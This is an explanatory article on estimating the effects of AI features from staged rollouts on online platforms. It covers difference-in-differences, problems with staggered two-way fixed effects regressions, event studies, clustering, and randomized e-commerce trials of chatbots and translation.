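# Natural experiments from staged AI feature rollouts on online platforms

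## What a staged rollout is and what it lets researchers compare

A staged rollout is the release of a feature to some users, places or products before others. Online companies have released software this way for years, and they do the same with AI features, such as an assistant that drafts replies for support staff, a translation tool for sellers or a chatbot inside a web browser. Until the release is complete, some people have the feature and others like them do not. Economists compare the two groups to estimate the feature's effect in ordinary use. For example, in *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied the staged introduction of an AI assistant using data on 5,172 customer support agents.

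In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control give a treatment to some units (people, shops, countries) and not others, in a way that allows a fair comparison. Here the treatment is the AI feature, and how fair the comparison is depends on why the company gave it to some units first.

### Why companies release features in stages

Companies stage rollouts mainly because they fear faults. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), which calls the practice "phased release", describes its key advantage as limiting the risk of launching to everyone at once. AI features give companies good reason to be cautious. In August 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) described launches that large technology companies reversed within days. But a slow release delays a useful feature for most customers, so many rollouts are quick. Apple's App Store,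 for example, lets developers spread an update over seven days, which is enough time to detect crashes but far too little to learn whether the update changes how people work.

Companies also stage releases to measure a feature's effect. According to *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021), LinkedIn gives a new feature to 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50% of users at a time. The small steps limit the damage if something breaks, and engineers may still change the feature during them. The 50% step is used to estimate the effect, because two groups of equal size give the most precise comparison. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) sets the pace by the calendar, by the sample size needed to detect an effect, or by the risk the company will accept. If the pace depends on early results, it can mislead anyone who later compares users by when they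 got access without knowing the rule that set the pace.

Other reasons have little to do with testing. A firm may introduce a feature one team at a time because it has too few licences for all its staff or only a few trainers. A feature that handles language may reach Poland later because it has to work in Polish first. Companies may also limit a feature to more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), tasks that start automatically when an email arrives are available on the Plus and Pro plans but not on the Free and Go plans.

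Regulation can also delay a rollout in some regions, though its role may be disputed. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rule book for the largest platforms, for keeping the new Siri off European iPhones and iPads. According to Newsday, a European Commission spokesman told reporters that nothing in the Act prevents the launch and that the decision was Apple's alone. Sometimes companies give no reason. Google has extended its Gemini assistant in the Chrome browser region by region, according to Dent (2026) in *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East*. It has also kept Gemini Spark out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK without explanation, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth*.

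### Two comparisons that mislead

Suppose a company runs two support offices, North and South. North gets an AI assistant on 1 April, and South gets it in the summer. The invented figures below are the number of customer chats the average agent resolves per hour.

| | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (assistant from April) | 10.0 | 12.5 | +2.5 |
| South (no assistant yet) | 8.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 |
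| North's lead over South | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |

South's figure also rose, without the assistant, perhaps because spring brings easier questions or because the company simplified its returns form. A manager who looks only at North may credit the assistant with all of its 2.5-chat rise. A before-and-after comparison attributes the effect of everything that changed between March and May to AI. The problem is worst when a change has one date for everybody. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer emailed all the engineers at once, telling them to double their output with AI. They did not try to estimate the email's separate effect, because they could not have distinguished it from anything else that changed across the company at the time.

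Comparing the offices in May is also misleading, but for a different reason: North leads by 3.5 chats, but it already led by 2.0 in March. Keen and able people tend to take up new tools first, so a comparison of users with non-users mostly reflects differences that existed beforehand. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations ahead of other developers in pull requests (proposed code changes that go to review before they join a project). A standard deviation measures the usual spread within a group, and a lead of two is very large.

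### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among those who did not get the feature from the change among those who did. We use South's rise of 1.0 to estimate how much North would have risen without the assistant. That rise would have brought North to 11.0. North actually reached 12.5, so the estimated effect is 1.5 chats an hour.

The calculation rests on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the feature. North may outperform South by any margin, and the work may get easier over time, as long as that would affect both offices equally. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) compares this assumption with those behind simpler methods. A before-and-after comparison assumes that outcomes would have stayed the same without the feature, while comparing users with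 non-users assumes that access is as good as random. Parallel trends is a weaker assumption than either, but nobody can test it directly because it concerns what would have happened in North in May without the assistant. Researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier months, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they would have done so in May.

The same guide has a real case in which all three methods disagree. In 2014 some US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Between 2013 and 2014 the average death rate of adults under 65 rose by 9.3 per 100,000 in the counties of those states, and by 9.1 in the counties of states that had not expanded. The before-and-after comparison makes the insurance look harmful, while the comparison between counties in 2014 shows about 55 fewer deaths per 100,000 where Medicaid had expanded.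 Difference-in-differences gives roughly zero, or a fall of 2.6 per 100,000 when Baker and colleagues weight the counties by population. They offer these numbers as a teaching example, not as their best estimate of what Medicaid did. The unweighted figure is for the average county and the weighted one is for the average adult, and on a marketplace the effect on the average seller can likewise differ from the effect on the average sale.

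The estimate also depends on whether we assume that the two offices would have grown by the same number of chats or by the same percentage. South's rise of 1.0 is 12.5%. If North had grown by that percentage without the assistant, it would have reached 11.25, and the estimated effect shrinks to 1.25. We can't tell from the four averages which assumption is right. The rollout must also not have affected the March figures. If North's agents spent part of March training for the new tool, their starting point is too low and the estimate too high. The method also assumes that North's assistant doesn't affect South, which is doubtful on a marketplace where sellers compete for the same buyers. Most rollouts also have many start dates, and the usual regressions for such data can give badly wrong estimates.

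### Effect of access and effect of use

The 1.5 chats in the example are an effect of access: the average effect of having the assistant on offer, whether or not agents use it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose only half of North's agents ever used the assistant, and nobody in South did. If the other half of North gained nothing, the users must have gained 3.0 chats for the office average to rise by 1.5. That is the effect of use:

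effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference in the share of users = 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3.0

The estimated effect applies to people who use the tool because the company offered it. It doesn't measure what people who decline the tool would gain from it, and they may have good reasons for declining.

The division is valid only if access affects outcomes solely through use. If North's managers also raised everyone's targets, and that alone added 0.5 chats an hour, the assistant would account for only 1.0 of the 1.5, and the true effect of use would be 2.0, not 3.0. The division turns an error of 0.5 chats in the effect of access into an error of 1.0 in the effect of use, and it magnifies such errors more when fewer people use the tool.

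The two effects can differ widely, as they did in Alibaba's trial of an assistant for its customer service agents. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and use by 0.184. They measured use as the share of an agent's chats in a day that included an AI suggestion, so 0.184 is the effect for an agent who goes from never using suggestions to using one in every chat. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used a suggestion.

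Ni and colleagues used those agents to test the condition. If access had an effect by some other route, it should have appeared in these agents' results, but no significant effect did. The check is sensible but incomplete. An agent who reads a suggestion and then types a reply from scratch counts as not having used it, and the check cannot detect such reading among agents who sometimes clicked.

The effect of access is more useful to a firm that is about to buy licences and expects its staff to be about as willing to use the tool as North's. The effect of use is better for comparing two tools, because a strong tool that few people open can have the same effect of access as a weak one that everybody opens.

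### Who decides who goes first

Whether two groups' outcomes would have followed the same trend without the feature depends on how one group came to get it first. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) show formally that the less a researcher can say about how units came to get the treatment, the more the researcher must assume about how their outcomes move over time. A researcher who can say nothing about it must assume that, without the treatment, outcomes would not have changed apart from shifts common to everyone. Access rules can therefore be roughly ranked by how much they require a researcher to assume about outcomes.

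The strongest design is a randomised rollout, in which chance decides who gets the feature first. The groups then differ only by luck, and with enough people those differences average out. Parallel trends therefore holds without further assumptions, and Baker and colleagues note that a researcher could do without difference-in-differences altogether.

In other rollouts, managers set the schedule, and they know things about their teams that the researcher does not. If they pick teams for lasting qualities, such as North's general competence, the difference cancels out in the subtraction. Picking teams based on recent results is riskier. Suppose North normally resolves 11 chats an hour, had a bad March at 10, and got the assistant early because of it. North would have recovered to 11 anyway and then risen by 1.0 along with South. The estimated effect would be 1.5 chats, but 1.0 of that is recovery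 and only 0.5 is due to the assistant. Bad months usually pass, and Ghanem and colleagues show that choosing teams based on past shocks is harmless only if the shocks are expected to last.

People on a manager's schedule at least share an employer and a calendar, but users in different countries usually don't. Holidays, exchange rates, elections and rival products differ between countries and change at different times, and each change affects every user in the country at once. A million users in one country can therefore amount to little more than a single observation. A delay caused by a legal obstacle is in one way good for comparison, because the obstacle is unrelated to how users were doing. But the same law may also change which rival assistants people have in the meantime. Where a company gives no reason for a delay, as with Gemini Spark, researchers cannot tell what else sets the excluded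 countries apart.

A subscription or eligibility rule ranks lower than a country list because people are much more likely to pay for a subscription than to move country to get a chatbot. Subscribers are likely to be heavier users whose needs are growing, and some subscribe for the very feature under study. The difference in access between subscribers and free users may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI started moving paying ChatGPT users to GPT-6 on 7 October 2026 and free users the next day, with a different model for each group, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). Comparing the two groups after that date would compare two versions of GPT-6, since both groups have AI. Some eligibility rules are much better. A cut-off based on something users did years earlier, before anyone knew of the feature, may give a more credible comparison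 than a country list.

The user's own choice ranks last. Comparing people with their own past accounts for lasting differences, such as the early adopters' head start at the software company, but not for the timing of adoption. A developer may try a coding assistant in the week a big project starts, when output would have jumped anyway. People also adopt when they expect to gain, so the result may not hold for those who did not adopt.

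The steps on the ladder are less even than they look. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, argues that a natural experiment differs from a randomised one in kind, not degree. In a randomised experiment, someone knows each unit's chance of getting the treatment, whereas in a natural experiment, as Titiunik defines it, a factor outside the study determines who gets the treatment and nobody knows those chances. On that view, the biggest gap is between the first and second rungs, and a tool that people adopt whenever they like does not create a natural experiment, because no outside factor determines who uses it. The term's usage varies, and some writers reserve it for lotteries run by someone other than the researcher.

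### What a field setting adds

A laboratory task avoids most of these problems because the experimenter can assign the tool at random. It can also include people whom field studies miss. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, and then another exercise without AI. A study inside one firm would have covered a much narrower range of education, because firms hire selectively.

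But the participants had no boss and no backlog, and the task was over in one sitting. Workers on a real platform have pay and a reputation at stake, and they can ignore a tool that wastes their time. They also get better at using it, or give up on it, over weeks and months. Alibaba's agents used the suggestions more as the four-week trial went on, and at the software company the gains kept growing as developers used the tool more. Other people adjust as well. In the Alibaba trial, customers whose agents had the assistant wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures.

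## How effects are estimated when access starts at different dates

The example of North and South had one start date and covered two months. Most staged rollouts have several start dates, and researchers follow the units for much longer. An example with three offices and three measurements is enough to show what changes. North gets the assistant at the start of June, South at the start of September, and a third office, Central, never gets it. The figures are again invented and measure chats resolved per agent per hour.

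| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (assistant from June) | 10.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| South (assistant from September) | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Central (no assistant) | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

Without the assistant, every office would have improved by 1.0 chat between one measurement and the next, so the parallel trends assumption holds exactly. North's agents gain 1.0 chat from the assistant in June and 3.0 in September, with practice. South's agents gain 1.0 in September. A sound method should recover these three effects, or a sensible average of them.

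### One effect for each cohort and date

A cohort is all the units that got the feature at the same date. The basic quantity is the group-time average treatment effect, ATT(g, t), which is the average effect at time t on the cohort that first got the feature at time g. (ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated".) In the notation of Baker and colleagues:

ATT(g, t) = average of Yᵢₜ(g) − Yᵢₜ(∞) over all units i in cohort g

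Yᵢₜ(g) is unit i's outcome at time t if it gets the feature at g, and Yᵢₜ(∞) is its outcome if it never gets it. Nobody can observe Yᵢₜ(∞) for a unit that already has the feature, so researchers fill the gap with difference-in-differences:

estimate of ATT(g, t) = (cohort g's average change from g − 1 to t) − (the controls' average change from g − 1 to t)

The starting point, g − 1, is the last period before the cohort got access. The controls must still lack the feature at time t. They may be never-treated, meaning they don't get it at any point in the data, or not-yet-treated, meaning they get it after t.

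Between March and June, North rose by 2.0 while South and Central each rose by 1.0, so using either as the control gives an effect of 1.0 for North in June. By September, only Central still lacked the assistant. North had risen by 5.0 since March and Central by 2.0, so the estimated effect for North is 3.0. South rose by 2.0 between June and September, and subtracting Central's rise of 1.0 gives an effect of 1.0. All three estimates match the true effects.

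In real data, estimates from different control groups rarely match this closely, and each kind of control has its own weakness. Units that never get a feature may be unusual, such as a country where the company faces a legal obstacle or a team whose work the tool can't handle. Units that get it later are probably more like the early ones, but if a manager picks each team's date by looking at its recent results, their trends may differ too. For the Medicaid data, Baker and colleagues prefer to use every county that had not yet expanded the program, because this gives them more data than the never-treated counties alone.

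A staggered rollout can also run out of controls. Without Central, every office would have the assistant in September, and nobody could estimate its effect in either office that month. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of staggered designs, because late periods lack the untreated units needed to estimate what would have happened without the feature. When everyone eventually gets the feature, researchers usually discard the data from the last cohort's start date onwards and use that cohort as the control until then. If a company completes its rollout in six weeks, researchers can therefore estimate only six weeks of effects, even if they have years of later data.

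### How the usual regression goes wrong

For decades, economists took a shortcut. They put all the data into one two-way fixed effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β·Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

The constant αᵢ captures permanent differences between unit i and other units, and λₜ captures what is common to all units in period t. Dᵢₜ is 1 if the unit has access and 0 if not, and εᵢₜ is everything else. The coefficient β is meant to measure the effect of access. Callaway and Sant’Anna (2026), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, still call this regression by far the leading approach in applied work. With two groups and two periods, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate, but with several start dates it can be quite different.

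Between June and September, South rose by 2.0 and North by 3.0, so the difference-in-differences is −1.0, although every true effect of the assistant is positive. North already had the assistant in June, and its effect there grew from 1 to 3 over the summer as agents got better at using it. The calculation subtracts this extra gain of 2 from the 1 that South gained from the assistant, as if it were ordinary growth that South should have matched. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, call comparisons like this one, whose control group already has the treatment, "forbidden comparisons", a term they borrow from Borusyak and Jaravel.

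No careful researcher would choose North as a control for South in September, but the regression does so automatically. Goodman-Bacon (2021) proved that β is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups in which one gets access and the other's status stays the same. Callaway (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, points out that this is pure arithmetic and doesn't depend on parallel trends. If the three offices are the same size, the decomposition is:

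| Who gets access | Control | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Central, which never gets it | 2.0 | 1/3 |
| South | Central, which never gets it | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| North | South, which does not have it yet | 1.0 | 1/6 |
| South | North, which already has it | −1.0 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 1.0. The true effects are 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.67, so the regression understates the benefit by 40%. Without Central, only the two comparisons between North and South remain, each with a weight of one half. The regression then gives (1.0 − 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0, even though the tool raised output in every office and month where agents had it.

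Goodman-Bacon's weights are always positive. They are larger for bigger cohorts and for cohorts that got access near the middle of the period studied, so adding a few months of data at either end can change β even if no effect has changed.

"Negative weights" appear when we write β as an average of the true effects rather than of comparisons. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull 2026) gives the formula, in which each unit's weight in a given period is proportional to the part of Dᵢₜ that the unit and period constants fail to predict. If we leave out Central, North has access in two of its three months, everyone has access in September, and overall access is one half. The predicted value for North in September is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. The actual value is only 1, so the weight is negative, and β falls as North's agents improve more by September. The full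 weighted sum is 1 × 1 − ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 0.

If the effect of access stayed constant over time, it would cancel out of North's June-to-September change and the comparison would not bias the estimate. Constant effects are unlikely for AI features, because the tools improve and users get better with practice, as developers did at the software company where gains kept growing. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the coding tool Cursor, rejects the assumption of constant effects because later adopters probably got a better product.

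### The repairs and how they differ

The corrected methods all exclude units that already have the feature from the control group. They differ in which untreated units and which earlier periods they use.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) estimate each ATT(g, t) separately with the formula above, always using the last period before access as the starting point, and then average the results. The researcher chooses the weights, usually cohort sizes, so it is clear whom the average describes. Sun and Abraham (2021) keep a regression but give it a separate coefficient for every combination of cohort and time since access. Their estimates are identical to those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method with never-treated controls.

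Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2024) first fit the unit and period constants using only observations without the feature. They then use those constants to predict, or "impute", what each unit with the feature would have done without it, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. For North in September, the prediction is 12.0 and the actual figure is 15.0, so the estimated effect is 3.0. Gardner (2022), in *Two-stage differences in differences*, proposes a closely related procedure. According to Baker and colleagues, the two procedures give the same estimates when every unit appears in every period and the researcher adds no control variables.

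All these methods give the same answers on the invented data because parallel trends holds in every period. When it doesn't hold, their answers can differ. Suppose North has four monthly measurements before June, and its May figure is one chat below normal. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method measures the change from May, so it overstates the June effect by 1.0. The imputation method measures the change from the four-month average, so it overstates the effect by only 0.25. Now suppose May was normal, but North was already gaining on the other offices by 0.2 chats a month before the assistant arrived. The June error is then 0.2 when measured from May and 0.5 when measured from the four-month average, which is centered two and a half months before June. Imputation is therefore less sensitive to a single odd month but more sensitive to a steady drift. It also requires parallel trends in the earlier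 periods, whereas Callaway and Sant'Anna's method requires it only from the last period before access.

Using more data from earlier periods usually makes estimates more precise, but not always, because the best weighting depends on how outcomes are correlated over time. Baker and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen, Sant'Anna and Xie that derives the most precise weights for combining all the valid comparisons. Other recent work explores options between estimating one effect for everybody and estimating a separate effect for every cohort and date. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that full flexibility removes the bias but leaves researchers to decide how to specify the model.

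On marketplaces, researchers often try to fix the two-way regression by matching each seller who got a feature with a similar seller who didn't. They then run the regression on the matched pairs, but the estimates are still biased. *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (2026) finds three biases in this procedure. Two come from effects that vary over time or between cohorts, as before. The third arises because the cohorts contain different kinds of sellers, and it persists even if the feature has the same effect on everyone.

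Companies also withdraw features, but the methods above assume that access, once given, lasts. Baker and colleagues' *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025) describes several estimators for treatments that switch on and off. The simplest assume that past access has no effect on present outcomes. This is doubtful for an assistant that suggests replies, because an agent who has learned good phrasing from it will probably keep using that phrasing after losing access.

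### How often the choice of method matters

The arithmetic shows that the regression can be badly wrong, but not that it usually is. Hull had AI agents search ten general economics journals and re-run 1,430 analyses from 116 papers with staggered start dates. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same protocol to 355 analyses from 40 papers in two business journals, where the treatment is often a decision by a firm or platform. Both studies compared the two-way regression with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and with imputation.

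| | Economics (Hull) | Business (Proserpio) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate changes sign, Callaway and Sant'Anna | 14.9% | 25.1% |
| Estimate changes sign, imputation | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Average increase in standard error, Callaway and Sant'Anna | 40% | 61% |
| Average increase in standard error, imputation | 9% | 30% |

Many of the sign changes involve estimates close to zero, where a little noise can flip the sign. Hull estimates that the regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign in only 2.4% of cases when judged by Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, and in 0.7% when judged by imputation. In the typical analysis he examined, negative weights made up 1.4% of the total. Proserpio also allowed for noise, but the disagreement did not shrink. The business sample is small, though, so a single paper can change its figures.

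The two studies show when the methods tend to disagree, but not which method was right in a given case, because a failure of parallel trends can also make the estimates differ. In Hull's data, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of units treated throughout was associated with 7.3 points more sign changes for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. A similar rise in the share of never-treated units was associated with 2.0 points fewer for imputation. Proserpio found the disagreement concentrated in data where units enter and leave, and in studies without never-treated units.

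Two-way regression is least reliable when everyone eventually gets the feature, as often happens in AI rollouts. A study of such a rollout that reports only this regression deserves suspicion, especially if users reportedly improved with practice. Where a large group never got the feature, its estimate is probably close to correct. Baker and colleagues advise against using it because the alternatives are easy to run. Hull takes no position on whether the error rates he reports are low enough to dismiss the concern, and he stresses that the newer methods give less precise estimates.

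### What random start dates add

In a randomised rollout, parallel trends holds by design. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2022) shows that, if units in such a rollout don't react before they get access, β in the two-way regression is a weighted average of the effects of getting the feature at various dates compared with never getting it. The weights add up to one.

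But random dates alone do not rule out negative weights. Suppose a coin toss decides whether North or South goes first, and either office would gain 1 chat in its first period with the assistant and 3 in its second. Without Central, the regression gives 0 whichever office goes first. Athey and Imbens need the further assumption that outcomes depend on whether a unit has the feature, not on how long it has had it. They call this assumption very strong, but under it a random schedule does protect the sign of the estimate. Hull mentions a related proof, by himself and Borusyak, that β equals an average with no negative weights when treatment is as good as random.

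A randomised rollout still has large advantages. Baker and colleagues note that when dates are randomised, more precise estimators than difference-in-differences are available. The margin of error also has a clear meaning, since it measures how much the estimate would have varied if the dates had been drawn differently. This suits company data, which often cover every user rather than a sample from a larger population.

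Researchers can't easily use outcomes alone to check a company's claim that its rollout schedule was random. Athey and Imbens prove that without further assumptions or information, any pattern of outcomes is compatible with random dates. To see whether early and late cohorts were alike, researchers need to compare them on something the feature cannot have affected, such as each team's size or its results in the previous year.

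### Event studies and the check on earlier trends

An event study lines up the cohorts by time since access instead of calendar date and gives one estimate for each period before and after. In the office example, event time 0 is June for North and September for South, and the average effect is 1.0. At event time 1, only North has an estimate, 3.0. The plotted line rises from 1.0 to 3.0, and the rise is real because North's own effect grew. But if South's effect had been 3.0 from the first day and North's a constant 1.0, the line would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.0 even though neither effect had declined. A careful study therefore also plots the line for only the cohorts that appear at every point. Sun and Abraham showed that when an event study uses an ordinary two-way regression and effects develop differently across cohorts, the estimate for one period also picks up effects from others.

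Estimates for the period before access serve as a check on the parallel trends assumption. If they show the early cohort already pulling ahead, the assumption looks doubtful, and if they stay near zero, authors usually call it plausible. Baker and colleagues' Medicaid comparison, extended to the years 2009 to 2019, shows how little this check can reveal. None of the estimates for years before 2014 differed significantly from zero, which many authors would report as a pass. Yet those estimates averaged about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, larger in size than all but one of the estimated effects afterwards.

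A flat line is weak reassurance partly because it covers only the time before access, and a rival product or a new manager can arrive later. The test may also lack the precision to detect a divergence large enough to matter. Relying on a passed test can even increase the error. Suppose North was gaining on the others, but a poor final month, due to chance, hid the rise. The estimate then starts from that month, so it is too large because of both the hidden trend and the low start.

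Even with a single start date, the estimate can depend on which earlier periods are used as the baseline. The yearly estimates for 2014 to 2019 averaged a fall of 0.70 deaths per 100,000. A two-way regression on the same data gave a fall of 2.53 because it measures the change from the average of all earlier years rather than from 2013 alone.

Rambachan and Roth (2023) replace the pass-or-fail test with a range. The researcher assumes that, apart from any effect of access, the two groups diverge in each period by no more than some limit, such as the largest divergence between two neighbouring periods before access. In the Medicaid data that limit was about 4 deaths, and the estimated effect for 2014 was −2.6. Under this assumption, the true effect lies between −6.6 and 1.4. Allowing for sampling error widens the interval to between −11.1 and 5.1, which is too wide to be of much use. The interval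 is wider still for later years because the divergence can build up.

The same method can make a good case stronger. If North's lead over the other offices had never changed by more than 0.3 chats between two measurements, a first-period effect of 1.5 would hold up well, because the offices would have had to diverge five times as fast as ever before to produce it by themselves. Bilinski and Hatfield (2026) propose testing whether the earlier data can exclude a divergence big enough to explain the whole effect. The study then has to provide evidence against such a divergence, whereas the usual test is easier to pass with noisy data, in which nothing is significant.

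### Anticipation and other events at the same date

All these methods assume that a feature has no effect before a unit gets it. Suppose a marketplace tells sellers in May that free AI translation will arrive in June. Some will hold back their foreign listings for a few weeks, which lowers May's sales and raises June's. Researchers can correct for this by treating the announcement as the start of treatment and using April as the baseline, so that the estimate includes the effect of the announcement. This correction fails if the company announces the tool to all sellers, because those due to get it in September may hold back listings too, and the method needs them as unaffected controls.

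Events that coincide with the rollout are harder to deal with. Companies often ship several changes in one update, and if the new assistant comes with a faster page, the estimate is the joint effect of both. An event that reaches all units on the same calendar date cancels out, but no estimator can separate the feature from an event that reaches only the early cohort. Having several cohorts helps if the other event did not follow the same schedule. For example, a tax cut in one country cannot explain a rise in sales that appears in five countries at five different launch dates.

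If the feature is open to only some users within each place, researchers can use triple differences. Suppose that a translation tool opens to clothing sellers in Poland, and that in the same week the platform cuts postage for all Polish sellers. Sales then rise by 9% for Polish clothing sellers and 6% for other Polish sellers. In Czechia, which has neither change, they rise by 2% and 1%. The estimated effect of the tool is (9 − 6) − (2 − 1) = 2 percentage points. This assumes that without the tool, the gap between clothing and other sellers would have changed by the same amount in both countries. A Polish event such as the postage cut doesn't bias the estimate if it affects both kinds of seller equally. When start dates are staggered, running two ordinary difference-in-differences and subtracting one from the other can give severely biased estimates if not-yet-treated units serve as controls,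 according to a 2025 result by Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna that Baker and colleagues report in their supplement.

### Synthetic control

When a single country gets a feature first and no other country resembles it, the synthetic control method builds a comparison from several countries. It weights the countries without the feature so that their average follows the first country's outcomes as closely as possible before the launch. If a mixture of 60% Austria and 40% Netherlands matched German sales for the three years before launch, the same mixture afterwards estimates what German sales would have been without the feature. The method needs a long record from before the launch, because many mixtures will fit a few months by luck, and it fails for a country so extreme that no mixture comes close. To judge whether a gap after launch is unusual, researchers repeat the exercise for each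 control country as if it had got the feature. With 19 control countries, the strongest possible result is that the first country's gap is the largest of the 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20. Arkhangelsky and colleagues (2021) combined the method with difference-in-differences, so that the mixture has to match only the earlier trend, not the level.

### Counting the units that matter

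A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance. The usual formula assumes that observations are independent, which is false when thousands of users share a country, a manager or a public holiday. Researchers therefore cluster their standard errors, which allows observations in the same group to be correlated. The groups should match the level at which the company assigned access, whether that was the agent, the team or the country. When start dates are random, Athey and Imbens show that clustered standard errors are, if anything, too large, so they err on the side of caution.

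Take a feature that opens in two countries while two others wait. Apart from the feature, each country's growth in posts also varies by its own random amount, typically 2 percentage points either way. The standard error of the comparison is

2 × √(1/2 + 1/2) = 2 percentage points.

The number of posts does not appear in the formula. With ten million posts per country, the noise from individual posts is practically zero, but the country-level noise remains. A researcher who clusters by user would get a standard error close to zero and could report almost any difference between the countries as an effect of AI.

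Even a standard error of 2 percentage points makes the estimate look too certain, because four countries are too few to show reliably how much countries vary. In large samples, an estimate is significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. With two countries on each side, it has to be 4.3 times its standard error, or 8.6 percentage points here. There are also only six ways to choose two countries out of four, so if they were chosen by chance and the feature had no effect, the two that got it would still grow the most one time in six. A test based on chance assignment therefore can't reach the conventional limit of one in twenty with this design.

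Clustering at the level of assignment is not a universal rule. Each state decided whether to expand Medicaid, but Baker and colleagues cluster by county, a choice they admit is controversial. They treat whatever else happened to a state in those years as fixed rather than random, so it counts as a possible violation of parallel trends and belongs in the sensitivity analysis. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) discuss the same option in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*. Clustering by user in a four-country launch would still leave uncertainty about national events, so a study that did this would have to show, with bounds like Rambachan and Roth's, that those events did not produce the result. Hull and Proserpio excluded analyses with fewer than ten effective clusters from their main comparisons because such estimates are unstable.

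A long record from before the launch can partly make up for having few countries. With three years of monthly data, researchers can measure how much outcomes in the same four countries usually diverge and check whether the gap after launch is unusually large. This assumes that the countries would have kept varying as they did before, which would fail if a rival chatbot launched in only one of them.

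## Rollouts with random assignment: online retail and workplace assistants

A launch in four countries gives researchers four units to compare, but a company that assigns a feature to individual customers at random can give them thousands or millions. A large cross-border online shopping platform ran seven randomized trials between September 2023 and June 2024, while it was adding generative AI to its business. It randomly chose which consumers got the AI version in six trials and which products did in the trial of ad titles. A group of researchers, some with ties to the platform, analysed the results. They had data on each consumer or product for the first five trials in the table, but for the last two they had only summary figures from the platform's own analysts, with no measure of uncertainty.

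| Workflow | What the control group got | Sample | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic message that no help was available | 44,614 consumers | Sales +16.3% |
| Search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation into English | 1.8 million consumers | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | 4.8 million consumers | Sales +2.1% |
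| Push messages on phones | Standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million consumers | Sales +1.6%, not significant |
| Titles of Google ads | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | Sales −4.5%, not significant |
| Defence against chargebacks | Sellers, then outsourced workers | About 30,000 consumers | Successful defences +15% |
| Translation in live customer chats | Agents in the Philippines writing in English | About 200,000 consumers | Satisfaction +5.2% |

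(A chargeback is a customer's demand that the bank reverse a card payment.)

In the trials with detailed data, the two groups were similar beforehand in age, time on the platform and recent purchases, as expected with random assignment. But even very large trials can give imprecise estimates. In the push message trial, only about 0.16% of consumers bought anything on the day studied, and a few expensive orders can swing total sales. Allowing for sampling error, the data are consistent with anything from a 5% fall in sales to an 8% rise. The AI messages did raise the share of consumers who bought something by 3.0%, a statistically significant increase.

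The platform also diluted the effect in that trial by sending AI-written messages to only about 40% of the treatment group, to limit the risk. The 1.6% is therefore an effect of access. Dividing it by 0.4 gives a 4% effect of use, provided that the recipients within the group were also chosen at random.

### What the AI replaced

The 16.3% gain came from consumers who asked about a product before buying it. The platform reserves most of its human agents for problems after a sale, so the control group received an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. The experiment therefore compared the chatbot with no help at all, and the notice may have discouraged some people from buying.

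The platform also sent some consumers to human agents, and others to a chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a human. The average spending in the four groups shows how much the result depends on the comparison:

| Help before buying | Spending per consumer | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.69 | |
| Human agents | $1.89 | +12% |
| Chatbot | $1.96 | +16% |
| Chatbot, with human agents if needed | $2.11 | +25% |

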